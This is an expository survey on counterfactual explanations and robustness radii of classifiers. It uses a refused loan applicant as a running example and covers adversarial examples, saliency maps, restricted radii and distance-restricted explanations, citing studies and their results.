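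The premise is harder to defend when two moves are almost equally short. At the second bank, which accepts either a high income or a low debt, the applicant with an income of 40.1 needs 9.9 more income or 10 less debt, and a 1% difference in length hardly makes income the more informative answer. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, because the most helpful one also depends on what the person can change and how likely the change is. A single counterfactual may rest on a correct fact that she can't change. If the bank also reports moves slightly longer than the minimal one, a weaker version of the premise still holds, namely that short decisive differences are the ones worth reporting but length alone isn't enough to choose among them.

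### Small by whose measure?

A change that is small under the metric may also seem large to the applicant. The L2 norm treats a thousand of income and a thousand of debt as equal, but she may find one much harder to change than the other. In an image, the smallest decisive change may be invisible to a person. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study that found a notable mismatch between widely used measures of counterfactual quality and what users preferred, followed by interviews with 43 people to find out how they choose. Wachter and colleagues let the choice of metric depend on the case, so the premise is true only if whoever chooses the metric has the applicant's question in mind.

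### Checking an explanation from outside

The applicant may not trust the bank to report her radius honestly. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what outsiders can verify. The auditor sees a random sample of people with the model's decisions and explanations, but can't submit new cases. An explanation is a region around the person and a simple rule that should match the model there. A robustness radius has this form, with a ball as the region and "refuse everyone" as the rule. The auditor has to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning the rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the people in the region.

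The amount of data this takes depends on the locality λ, the smallest probability that a random person falls into one of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditor there are a model and explanations that require a sample of roughly 1/λ people, up to a factor that depends on the required accuracy. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a sample of about that size. The model and explanations in the proof use boxes with a single label, as does a claim about an L∞ radius. If hardly anyone in the sample falls inside the box, the auditor has little to compare the bank's claim with.

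λ shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose every feature is spread evenly over its range, independently of the others, and the bank claims that its decision is the same for everyone in a box extending 10% of each feature's range on either side of the applicant. With two features, the box contains 0.2² of all people, so one person in 25 is a useful comparison. With ten features, it contains 0.2¹⁰, or about one person in 10 million. Linear explanations can face the same problem. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three nested spheres in d dimensions, where the middle sphere has one label and the other two have the opposite label. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, which for d = 10 is about 1 in 20,000.

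Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that in such settings, users who pool their decisions and explanations can't verify the explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. One approved neighbour inside the ball is enough, however, to refute a claimed radius. They add that passing their audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust, because an explanation can match the model and still mislead. For example, a bank could report accurate moves but mislead applicants by always leaving out the second of two nearly equal ones.

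### Experiments with users

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether counterfactuals help people understand a model. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite several studies in which single counterfactuals improved people's measured task performance, and others that found no such improvement. In their own experiment, 236 people online estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest that used ten features. Participants were randomly assigned to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals showed which changes would have lowered the predicted price by 50,000 euros. The single counterfactual came from a method that finds the closest such change while keeping some features fixed. The interval counterfactual instead gave ranges, each 10% as wide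 as the feature's full range, so it resembles a move with a small box around its endpoint. No group received a radius around the original house.

In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the prediction and the explanation and estimated the true price. Interval counterfactuals reduced their error by 0.164 on a standardised scale compared with no explanation (p < 0.05). Single counterfactuals reduced it by 0.123, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the types of explanation, so their data don't establish their claim that intervals are clearly superior.

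In the next 20 rounds, participants also had to predict the model's output before seeing it. This tested their understanding of the model more directly, and none of the explanations made a significant difference. In the final 30 rounds, they chose between the model's estimate and their own. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the control group (log-odds coefficient 3.989, p < 0.01), though not when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Single counterfactuals again had no significant effect. The intervals therefore made people rely more on the model without making them significantly better at predicting its output. Relying on it was still reasonable, since participants' own estimates tended to have larger errors than the model's.

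*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 study of loan decisions, is closer to the applicant's situation, but its results are less encouraging. Participants who received counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those who received only the AI's output (z = −2.88, p = 0.039). They also understood their explanations less well than participants who received feature-based explanations (z = −3.018, p = 0.015). Six participants still described the counterfactuals as helpful and easy to read.

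## When the smallest change means nothing to a person

The refused applicant can understand her minimal move because income and debt mean something to her. For an image classifier, the same search usually produces a faint pattern of noise. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly and found small changes that made it label them "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. If someone asks why the network didn't label the original photograph an ostrich, it is true but unhelpful to answer that the photograph lacked this pattern.

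The change is faint because it spreads over the whole image. It is not especially short. In an image with 150,528 values, its L2 length would be about 2.5, roughly the length of a change that switches six values from black to white.

### One search problem for both

Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change r that gives an image x with m values a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

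Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write the search for a counterfactual as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where y′ is a label that x doesn't have. With x′ = x + r, the L2 norm as the distance and l as the label y′, the two problems are the same. The condition that all values stay between 0 and 1 only limits which inputs are permitted, much as the example bank permits no negative debts.

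The versions that computers solve also match. Szegedy and colleagues minimise c × ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), adjusting c until the label changes. The loss is large if the network is far from giving the label l. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the usual form for both fields as d(x, x′) + λ × d′(f(x′), y′). Here f(x′) now stands for the model's output, and d′ measures how far it is from the desired one. Dividing the first expression by c turns it into the second, with λ = 1/c.

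Methods for finding counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples can still differ in how they measure distance and how they search. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on how far apart the methods' solutions can be, and check these bounds on several real datasets.

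### The meaning of the features

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They argued that adversarial examples explain so little because researchers had used distances that favour tiny changes to many features, and because the resulting images were not realistic enough to count as possible worlds.

Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel. That change is as sparse as possible, and people can see it, but it still explains nothing. Altered images can also fool a network after someone prints them and photographs the prints, so they are possible in the real world.

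On their own account, a counterfactual explains a decision only if the changed features mean something to the person, as income and body-mass index do and the redness of one pixel doesn't. The features need not be good reasons for the decision. If changing an applicant's race would have got them the job, this explains the rejection and also shows it was indefensible.

Browne and Swift suggest looking for meaningful features inside the network. In their invented example, the network would have labelled an image "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But they also describe a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and others with no discernible meaning. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons seemed just as meaningful as single ones. A network may therefore have no ready-made list of features for describing the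 move.

### Errors and near misses

Freiesleben doesn't think the meaning of the features can define an adversarial example. In his loan example, an applicant gets the loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. Anyone can understand this change, but it deceives the model. Conversely, some researchers have produced image counterfactuals that seem meaningful.

He therefore defines the two differently. A counterfactual is an input with another label that is as close to the original as possible, whether or not its new label is correct. An adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance, but its new label must be wrong. To show the difference, he imagines an image classifier that never makes mistakes. For a picture of a 3, the nearest input with another label might be a 9 that looks much like that 3. The 9 is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples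 because all its labels are correct.

The argument also explains why unreadable moves are linked to errors in image recognition. If two pictures look the same to people and clearly show one thing, they have the same correct label, so a classifier that labels them differently must be wrong about at least one. A perfect classifier's minimal moves would therefore have to be visible.

With loans, it's much harder to tell whether a move leads to an error. The example bank would approve an applicant with an income of 42.4 and a debt of 26.8, but nobody can tell from these figures whether she would repay. Freiesleben acknowledges that correct labels are often unknown or expensive to obtain, and that the field has no formal account of misclassification that doesn't rely on them.

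He also explains why searches on images so often end in errors. The training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the network is unreliable on such inputs. He leaves open whether a better distance measure would solve the problem, but doubts it, because many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals and any sensible measure would also put them close together.

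The requirement that a counterfactual be as close as possible to the actual case matters for explanations. Suppose the smallest change that would get a woman a loan involves only her finances, and a slightly larger one also changes her gender. If the bank reports the larger change, gender appears to be a cause of the refusal even if it made no difference.

Freiesleben's definition settles which examples to call adversarial, but Browne and Swift give the better account of why a person can't use one as an explanation. The pets example meets Freiesleben's definition if the applicant wouldn't repay, yet she can still learn from it that pets affect the decision of the bank's model.

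### What an unreadable move is good for

Even when a person can't interpret the smallest change, it is still a fact that the network gives the altered image a different label. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know where the model's behaviour departs from what people expect.

The move may also reveal a weakness that other networks share. Szegedy and colleagues altered digit images to fool a network with two layers of 200 neurons, then gave the same images to a network with two layers of 100. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, but made no errors on images with random noise about one and a half times as strong as the alterations. They also trained a small network on altered examples. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% under standard training, but only when they altered the outputs of its inner layers as well as the images.

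Researchers disagree about why these moves exist. Freiesleben recounts several explanations, including rare pockets of the input space, the near-linearity of many models, and patterns that predict the label but that people ignore. If the last explanation is right, a move that means nothing to a person can point to real evidence that people cannot use.

The move is much less useful to a person affected by the decision. Suppose a network labels a patient's chest X-ray "pneumonia" and the minimal move is a faint pattern of noise. She can't tell from it what in her lungs led to the label. She might contest the label because a change no doctor could see would have reversed it. But Szegedy and colleagues found such a change for every image they tried, so nearly every patient could make the same objection. Her radius is more useful. If it is much smaller than usual for that network, her label is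 less stable than other people's, whatever the pattern looks like.

### More robust networks, more readable gradients

Networks with larger radii tend to have minimal moves that people find easier to interpret. To see how this can happen, suppose every real input has two features, the second of which is always 0, and the correct label depends on whether the first is positive. A classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ gets every real input right. At the input (5, 0), its radius is 5/√101, or about 0.5, and its minimal move is about (−0.05, −0.5), which mostly changes the irrelevant second feature. A classifier with the score x₁ makes the same decisions on real inputs, but its radius at (5, 0) is 5 and its minimal move is (−5, 0), which changes only the first feature.

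Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tested the connection on neural networks. A saliency map is a picture of the gradient of the chosen label's score, showing how strongly each pixel affects it. They measure how much an image x resembles its map g by the alignment

α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖₂.

For a linear classifier with score w·x and no constant term, g is w and the alignment equals the L2 radius, so a larger radius always means a closer resemblance.

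When a classifier has a constant term, the radius can be positive even if the alignment is 0. For the refused applicant, w·x is 120 − 120 = 0, so her alignment is 0, but her radius is 4. Etmann and colleagues prove that for such classifiers the radius is at most the alignment plus |b| / ‖w‖₂, where b is the constant. Her bound is 0 + 20/5 = 4, so her whole radius comes from the constant.

They trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven versions of a larger network, ResNet50, on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. A penalty on large gradients made some networks more robust than others. They used several attacks to estimate each network's radius at 1,000 images. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median radius. On the digits, it rose at first and then levelled off.

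Across images within one network, radius and alignment were highly correlated on the digits but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. Etmann and colleagues attribute this to the strong non-linearity that such a complex task requires. Their findings support choosing a more robust network to get more readable maps on average, but they don't show that photographs with larger radii have more readable maps within one network.

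Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability. In a digit image, black pixels have the value 0, so they add nothing to x·g, even where the map correctly shows that a missing stroke mattered. Rescaling or shifting the pixel values changes the alignment too.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, compare the gradient with the boundary rather than with the image. With two labels, the gradient at the nearest boundary point lies along the L2 minimal move. They prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance near x, the gradient at x differs from the gradient at that boundary point by at most λ × s(x). So where the gradient changes slowly, an ordinary saliency map shows roughly the direction of the minimal move.

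One study used three attacks to search for the nearest boundary point and measured the L2 difference between the gradients there and at the original image. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the average difference was 8.48 for a standard ResNet50 and 0.41 for one trained to resist L2 changes of up to 3. On 5,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 collection, robust training reduced the average from about 60 to 1.23. These figures may overstate how much more closely the gradients' directions agree, because robust training usually makes gradients shorter, and two short vectors differ little even if they point in different directions.

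Wang and colleagues checked whether the explanations highlighted the right object by using boxes that people had drawn around the objects in the ImageNet photographs. In the standard network, 47% of the scores from the gradient at the boundary fell inside the box, the same as for the ordinary gradient. Robust training raised both figures to 60%, but using the gradient at the boundary gave no improvement in either network. A method that adds up gradients along the line from the boundary point to the image did better, with 54% in the standard network and 74% in the robust one. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of boundary may not be enough to capture the relevant features.

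In the standard network, images whose gradient was closer to the gradient at the boundary tended to have more of their scores inside the box (a correlation of 0.46). The correlations with two other measures of how well the map fitted the box were −0.19 and 0.07. Some boxes missed part of the object or included too much background. Even a perfect box would only show where an explanation points, and a person may still not understand the change.

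### Networks trained to make moves readable

A 1-Lipschitz network, whose score can't change faster than its input, can be trained so that the smallest change that flips its decision leads towards the other class. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) use a training objective based on optimal transport, which pairs members of one class with members of the other so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. They prove that the gradient of an ideally trained network points along the line between an input and its partner. If a gap separates the two classes and the objective's margin is small enough, a step of length |f(x)| along this line ends at the nearest boundary point. The minimal move is then the first part of a path towards a real member of the other class.

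Serrurier and colleagues trained such networks on images of clothes, faces, cats and dogs, and on ImageNet. One of their measures, fidelity, is the correlation between the importance a map assigns to a group of pixels and the drop in the score when noise replaces those pixels. For saliency maps on ImageNet, fidelity was 0.240, compared with 0.004 for an ordinary network. It was 0.244 compared with 0.052 for detecting moustaches in photographs of faces, but only 0.091 compared with 0.080 for cats and dogs. They also compared the ImageNet maps with records of which parts of an image people find important. Their maps matched people's choices better than the maps from any of the more than 100 other networks they compared.

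Following the gradient produced a recognisable change in many of the images, such as a mouth opening or closing. These steps were longer than |f(x)|, so they went past the boundary. The direction of the move can be recognisable to a person, but a person might still not notice a change that stopped at the boundary. The changes were less clear on ImageNet, possibly because it is hard to define a good pairing for every two of the 1,000 classes.

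The 1-Lipschitz network, which had the readable gradients, was somewhat less accurate than the ordinary one. On ImageNet it reached 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for the ordinary network. On cats and dogs it reached 96%, compared with 98%. It also took three to six times as long to train. The balance between accuracy and robustness depends on the training objective. Béthune and colleagues prove that training only to maximise the average certified radius, with the radius counted as negative for errors, can produce a classifier barely better than chance, even if the classes don't overlap.

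### Boundary points unlike any real case

A minimal move can involve only features that people understand and still lead to a case that never occurs. Suppose a bank records income before and after tax and gives after-tax income a much larger weight. A minimal move would mostly raise after-tax income, and could end at an applicant who takes home more than she earns. The classifier with the score x₁ + 10x₂ has the same problem, because its minimal move ends at a point whose second feature is about −0.5, while that feature is 0 in every real input.

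Freiesleben describes several ways to keep counterfactuals realistic, such as penalising their distance from the nearest training example or respecting the causal links between features. The radius doesn't account for realism, because it treats every input in the ball alike.

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measure separately how close the boundary is and whether there is real data nearby. They study models with two parts: an encoder that turns an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a linear classifier that labels the embedding. They use the usual gradient estimate for the distance to the boundary, and measure support in the data by the distance from the embedding to its 20th-nearest example of the rival class. If this second distance is small, many real cases with the other label are close by.

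They then search for a change of label within a fixed distance of each embedding, using a fixed number of steps. A change counts as supported if it ends close enough to real examples of the new class. They ran this test on simple shapes, handwritten digits, chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters with plot summaries.

Models with nearly the same accuracy gave very different results. On the digits, two encoders differed by 1 percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search changed the label. On chest X-rays, the differences were 1 and 27 points. These comparisons are hard to interpret because each encoder has its own scale, so the same search distance may be long in one embedding space and short in another.

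A second experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear classifier from different random starting points. For film reviews with the language model BERT as the encoder, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places, but the share of successful searches varied by 33 percentage points. With one combination of encoders for posters and summaries, the share varied by 59 points and accuracy by 2. For one encoder on chest X-rays, the share varied by only 6 points. An applicant's radius and move can thus depend on the classifier's random starting point, even when that starting point hardly affects accuracy.

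Gemou and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome of the search. Distance to the boundary predicted it much better than accuracy did, and adding support in the data improved the predictions. The first result is unsurprising because the classifiers are linear, which makes the gradient estimate exact for any two labels. The second suggests that support contains information that the radius lacks. Across models, though, the rate of supported changes closely followed the rate of all changes, so the distinction matters less for ranking models than for judging a single move.

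In one case, the ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3 and stopped at a distance of 11.32 from examples of 3s. A search that also favoured points near real 3s changed the label and stopped at 6.06. Both searches ran in the embedding space, where a point may not correspond to any realistic image. Gemou and colleagues show the nearest real training image for illustration, but stress that it is not the counterfactual.

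Favouring real cases usually makes the change longer than the minimal move, so its length no longer equals the radius. Suppose the approved applicant most similar to the refused one had an income of 45 and a debt of 27. She scores 7 and is about 5.8 away from the refused applicant in the L2 norm. The example bank could then say that no change shorter than 4 would have altered the refusal, and that a real person about 5.8 away got the loan.

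## From a move to the features that matter

The refused applicant's minimal move involves only two figures. If a linear model instead used fifty features with weights of equal size, and her L2 radius were still 4, her minimal move would change all fifty features by about 0.57 each. A list of these changes would be correct, but no feature would stand out. Using the L1 norm tends to give shorter lists. Another option is to keep the L2 norm and calculate how far she would have to move if only certain features could change. With ten of the fifty features she would need a move of length 8.9, and with just one, 28.3.

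### Restricting the radius to chosen features

In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues define this quantity for any set S of features and call it Robustness-S. In the notation used here, the restricted radius is

s_S(x) = inf { ‖d‖ : f(x + d) ≠ f(x), and dᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S }.

The robustness radius of x can be restricted by letting only the features in S vary. This restricted radius is infinite if no change to these features alters the label.

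Adding features to S can shrink the restricted radius but can't increase it, because every decisive change that was available before is still available. When S contains every feature, the restricted radius equals s(x), so s(x) is the smallest restricted radius.

For a linear classifier in the L2 norm, the formula for the radius needs only one alteration, which is to leave out the weights of the features that can't change:

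s_S(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w_S‖₂,

where w_S lists the weights of the features in S. The refused applicant is 20 points short. Her restricted radius is 20/3, or about 6.67, for income alone, 20/4 = 5 for debt alone, and 20/5 = 4 for both.

In a linear model, the values of 1/s_S² for the separate features add up to the value for the whole set, so each feature's share of the total measures its contribution. For the applicant, the values are 0.0225 for income and 0.04 for debt, which add up to 0.0625, or 1/4². Debt therefore accounts for 64% of the total and income for 36%.

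The sum rule fails when the boundary isn't flat. The second bank accepts applicants with an income of at least 50 or a debt of at most 20. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, the restricted radius is 10 for income alone, 10 for debt alone and 10 for both together, so being able to change both features doesn't reduce the radius. If the bank required both conditions, the restricted radius would be infinite for either feature alone and 14.1 for the pair.

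A bank can also choose S to suit the applicant. If she can't change her age or past defaults, the restricted radius for the remaining features measures how far she is from a loan through changes she can make. It still treats those features as if each could change without affecting the others, which may be unrealistic.

### Which features to single out

Hsieh and colleagues judge a set R of supposedly relevant features by two criteria. Small changes to the features in R should be enough to flip the label, so the restricted radius of R should be low. If the features in R stay fixed, only large changes to the others should flip it, so the restricted radius of the remaining features should be high.

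If the bank in the example can name only one feature to the refused applicant, debt is the best choice by both criteria. She can flip the decision by changing her debt by 5, but if her debt is fixed, she needs a change of 6.67. For a linear classifier in the L2 norm, both criteria always select the same features, those with the largest weights.

The two criteria can conflict for other classifiers. Suppose a third bank approves anyone with an income of at least 50, and also anyone with a debt of at most 27 and savings of at least 8. An applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 30 and savings of 5. Income is the only single feature that can get her the loan, so it ranks highest on the first criterion. But if her income stays fixed, she can still get the loan by lowering her debt by 3 and raising her savings by 3, a move of length 4.2. If her debt or savings stays fixed instead, the shortest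 move has length 10. Debt and savings therefore both rank above income on the second criterion.

Most earlier tests of feature-based explanations "remove" a feature by setting it to a reference value and check how much the model's output changes. Hsieh and colleagues object that this undervalues any feature already at the reference value. If the reference is a black image, removing the pixels of a black dog changes nothing. A similar problem arises for the refused applicant if the reference is an average applicant, who earns 50 and owes 30. Her debt is also 30, so SHAP gives it no weight, although reducing it is the smallest change to a single feature that would get her the loan. Restricted radii require a metric instead of a reference value. If the bank recorded debt in hundreds instead of thousands, the restricted radius for debt alone would be 50, and income would appear to matter more.

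The number of possible sets doubles with each additional feature, so Hsieh and colleagues build R step by step. The simple version of their method, Greedy, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves one of the criteria. This fails when features matter only in combination. If a bank requires both high income and low debt, neither feature can flip the decision alone, so at the first step income and debt look as irrelevant as a feature the bank ignores.

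Their improved version, Greedy-AS, samples random groups of the features not yet chosen and estimates the restricted radius that would result from adding each group to R. It then fits a linear regression that predicts this radius from which features are in the group. A feature's coefficient measures its average contribution across the different groups, so the coefficients for income and debt also reflect the effect of groups that contain both. Greedy-AS adds the features with the best coefficients and repeats the procedure. In the experiments, each regression used 5,000 groups, and each step added 5% of the features.

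### Tests on images and text

Hsieh and colleagues estimated the restricted radii with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient search for label changes, and reset every fixed feature to its original value at each step. PGD can miss the smallest change that flips the label, so their values are upper bounds. The label can therefore seem harder to flip without changing a given set of features than it is.

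They ranked the pixels of 100 random images by several explanation methods and took the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 45% as the relevant set. For each method, they plotted the average restricted radius against the size of the set and measured the area under the curve. The results for handwritten digits and for photographs from ImageNet include these:

| Method | Digits: relevant pixels fixed (higher is better) | Digits: only relevant pixels change (lower is better) | ImageNet: relevant pixels fixed | ImageNet: only relevant pixels change |
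|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Greedy | 83.6 | 171.6 | 21.2 | 58.5 |
| Plain gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| Expected gradients | 93.2 | 91.1 | 26.9 | 48.8 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 101.5 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| Random ranking | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

Greedy-AS came first throughout, as expected, because it directly optimises these criteria. Its lead over the plain gradient in the last column was not statistically significant. Greedy's weak results are more informative, because they show that combinations of pixels matter. When only the relevant pixels could change, Greedy did slightly worse on ImageNet than a random ranking.

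A fairer comparison uses tests that Greedy-AS does not optimise. The insertion test starts from a reference image and restores the top-ranked pixels, and the deletion test replaces those pixels in the original with reference values. With random reference values, Greedy-AS did best on both tests for digits. On ImageNet it did best on insertion but significantly worse than SHAP on deletion. With an all-black reference, which SHAP also used internally, SHAP had the best deletion score on digits, 66 against 252 for Greedy-AS (lower is better). With an all-white reference, SHAP scored 648 and Greedy-AS scored 224. These reversals support the objection to reference values, because they show that the ranking of methods can depend on which reference is chosen.

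On the digits, Greedy-AS often highlighted black areas as well as white strokes. Part of the black background supports the label 7 because filling it in would make the digit look like a 9. The restricted radius, like the minimal move, has a targeted version. With this version, Greedy-AS explained why a 7 was not labelled 9 by highlighting the upper left of the image, where a stroke would close the loop. For the label 2, it highlighted the lower right, where a 2 has its horizontal stroke. These areas are much easier to understand than a faint pattern over the whole image.

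The method is slow, and its choice of pixels can change a lot when the image changes only slightly. It took about 14 seconds per digit and 136 seconds per ImageNet photograph, while a plain gradient took a fraction of a second. On a scale from 0 (the same pixels) to 1 (entirely different pixels), its sensitivity to image changes of length up to 0.1 was 0.61, compared with 0.20 for expected gradients and 0.85 for a random ranking. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the model itself causes this sensitivity, since the explanation follows the model's decision boundary.

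They also ran a small user study on a classifier that sorts sentences into ten topics. Thirty people with a computer science background read sentences with their correct topics and marked the 5 to 7 most relevant words in each. Ten people marked each sentence, and the words they marked most often served as the correct answer. Greedy-AS matched these words best overall, with a mean average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for expected gradients, 0.64 for SHAP and 0.25 for random words. For the most important word, its precision was 0.83, below the 0.93 of a rule-based method called Anchor.

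The study is weak evidence that Greedy-AS finds the words the classifier relies on. The participants marked words that fit the correct topic, and the classifier was right only 71% of the time. If the classifier relied on words that people wouldn't associate with the topic, a faithful explanation would have scored badly.

### A game over the parts of an image

Single pixels mean little to a person, but groups of them can correspond to objects. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) divide an image into non-overlapping parts and ask how robust the decision is to changes in each part.

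The worked example is a picture with sky, trees, a cat and grass. For simplicity, distance is the number of changed pixels rather than the size of the changes. Changing two pixels is enough to flip the label if they can be anywhere in the image. If the changes must stay within one part, it takes three pixels in the sky, three in the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass. These four restricted radii are all larger than the unrestricted radius of 2.

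In the simpler version of the problem, the feature robustness of the image is the largest of these numbers, which is 5, for the grass. Someone allowed to change up to seven pixels can therefore flip the label within any single part, but a limit of four is too low if they can change only the grass. The parts with the smallest numbers matter most to the decision. Here the sky is as sensitive as the cat, which should worry an engineer if the label was "cat".

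Wu and colleagues turn the search into a game between two players. The first player selects a part of the image, the second changes a value within it, and they repeat this until the label flips or the total change gets too large. The second player always tries to flip the label with as small a change as possible. The result is the ordinary radius if the first player helps, and the feature robustness, which is at least as large, if the first player works against the second. In this full version the first player can choose a different part at each turn, whereas the numbers for the cat picture assume that all changes stay within one part.

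The program searches a grid of regularly spaced inputs. Wu and colleagues prove that the error is at most half the diagonal of a grid cell, provided that the network's scores change slowly enough relative to the spacing. This condition is strict enough that the label must be constant within half a diagonal of every grid point in the search region. The midpoint between two neighbouring grid points lies within that distance of both, so the two points must have the same label unless there is an exact tie between labels. The guarantee is therefore useful for confirming that no change within a given distance flips the label, but of little use for measuring the distance to a change that does. It also doesn't cover distances measured by counting pixels, as in the picture of the cat.

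### Features that guarantee the decision

An explanation can also identify features that are enough to secure the decision, rather than features that could flip it. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) look for a set of features such that every input within distance e of x has the same label as x if it shares x's values for those features. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that removing any one feature would break this property. Another irreducible set may still have fewer features.

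They call such a set a distance-restricted abductive explanation. Its counterpart, a contrastive explanation, is an irreducible set of features that can flip the label with a change of length at most e while all the others stay fixed. A set of features can do this if its restricted radius is below e, and also at exactly e if the label changes on reaching the boundary, as it does for the refused applicant. Her three restricted radii are therefore enough to work out both kinds of explanation for every e:

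| Distance e (L2) | Sets that secure the refusal if fixed | Sets that can flip it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | The empty set | None |
| From 4 to just below 5 | {income}; {debt} | {income, debt} |
| From 5 to just below 6.67 | {debt} | {debt} |
| 6.67 or more | {income, debt} | {income}; {debt} |

At e = 6, for example, the bank can tell her that with a debt of 30, no income within 6 thousand of hers would have got her the loan. It can't give a similar guarantee about her debt with her income fixed, because owing 5 thousand less would have been enough.

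The first row holds for every classifier. If e is below the robustness radius s(x), no input within distance e has another label, so no feature has to stay fixed and the only explanation is the empty set. These explanations therefore contain features only when e is at least s(x). A bank that chose e without knowing the radius might get an empty explanation and wrongly conclude that none of the applicant's figures mattered.

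The two columns of sets determine each other. Fixing a set of features secures the decision exactly when the set contains at least one feature from every set that can flip it. Otherwise all the features of some flipping set would be free to change, and the label could flip. When the condition is met, the free features contain no complete flipping set, so the label can't change. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the irreducible sets that meet this condition, and that the same holds with the roles reversed. A program that has found some explanations of one kind can use them to search for the other kind.

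A smaller distance limit e can make the explanation much shorter. In one of their examples, a classifier gives the label 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1). With no limit on distance, all three features must be fixed to guarantee the label, because a large enough value of any one of them would flip it. Within L1 distance 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then be at most 3, which is below the threshold of 4.

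To find an abductive explanation, the program fixes all the features and then tries to free them one at a time. After each attempt, it uses a verification tool to check whether a change within distance e could flip the label. If so, it fixes the feature again. The result can depend on the order in which the program tries the features. At e = 4.5, the explanation for the refused applicant is {debt} if the program tries income first, and {income} if it tries debt first. If a check runs out of time, the program keeps the feature fixed, so the final set still guarantees the decision but may contain unnecessary features.

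This takes one check per feature. Earlier exact methods had handled networks with a few tens of ReLU neurons. Huang and Marques-Silva ran their method on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs but only five inputs, so five checks were enough.

With images, the number of features becomes the bottleneck. In *Distance-Restricted Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) save time by running many checks in parallel, each with a different number of pixels fixed, to find large groups of pixels that they can free together. They tested their program, SwiftXplain, on 25 images for each of six networks, using 60 processor cores. It took an average of 86 minutes per image for a convolutional network that reads digits and 74 minutes for one that reads traffic signs. Freeing the pixels one at a time didn't finish within four hours for any image on either network.

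The explanations fixed an average of 116 of the 784 pixels for the digits network, 174 of 1,024 for the traffic-sign network, and 447 for a simpler traffic-sign network. These sets come with a proof, unlike the pixels highlighted by Greedy-AS, but a list of 447 pixels is of little use to a person. The method suits a loan model with ten features much better, because an irreducible set might contain two or three of them.

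### Turning moves into weights

Many people expect an explanation to give each feature a weight. For a linear classifier, the L2 move provides these weights, because it is proportional to the model's own weights. *FIMAP*, by Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, extends this idea to other classifiers by training a neural network to predict the minimal move for any input.

In the first stage of training, a network learns to imitate the original classifier, which may have no usable gradient. In the second stage, another network learns to produce, for each input, a change that makes the first network give the other label, with a penalty on the length of the change. Reversing the signs of this change gives the feature weights. For the refused applicant, an ideally trained second network would produce (2.4, −3.2), so the weights would be −2.4 for income and 3.2 for debt. The positive weight means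 that more debt favours a refusal.

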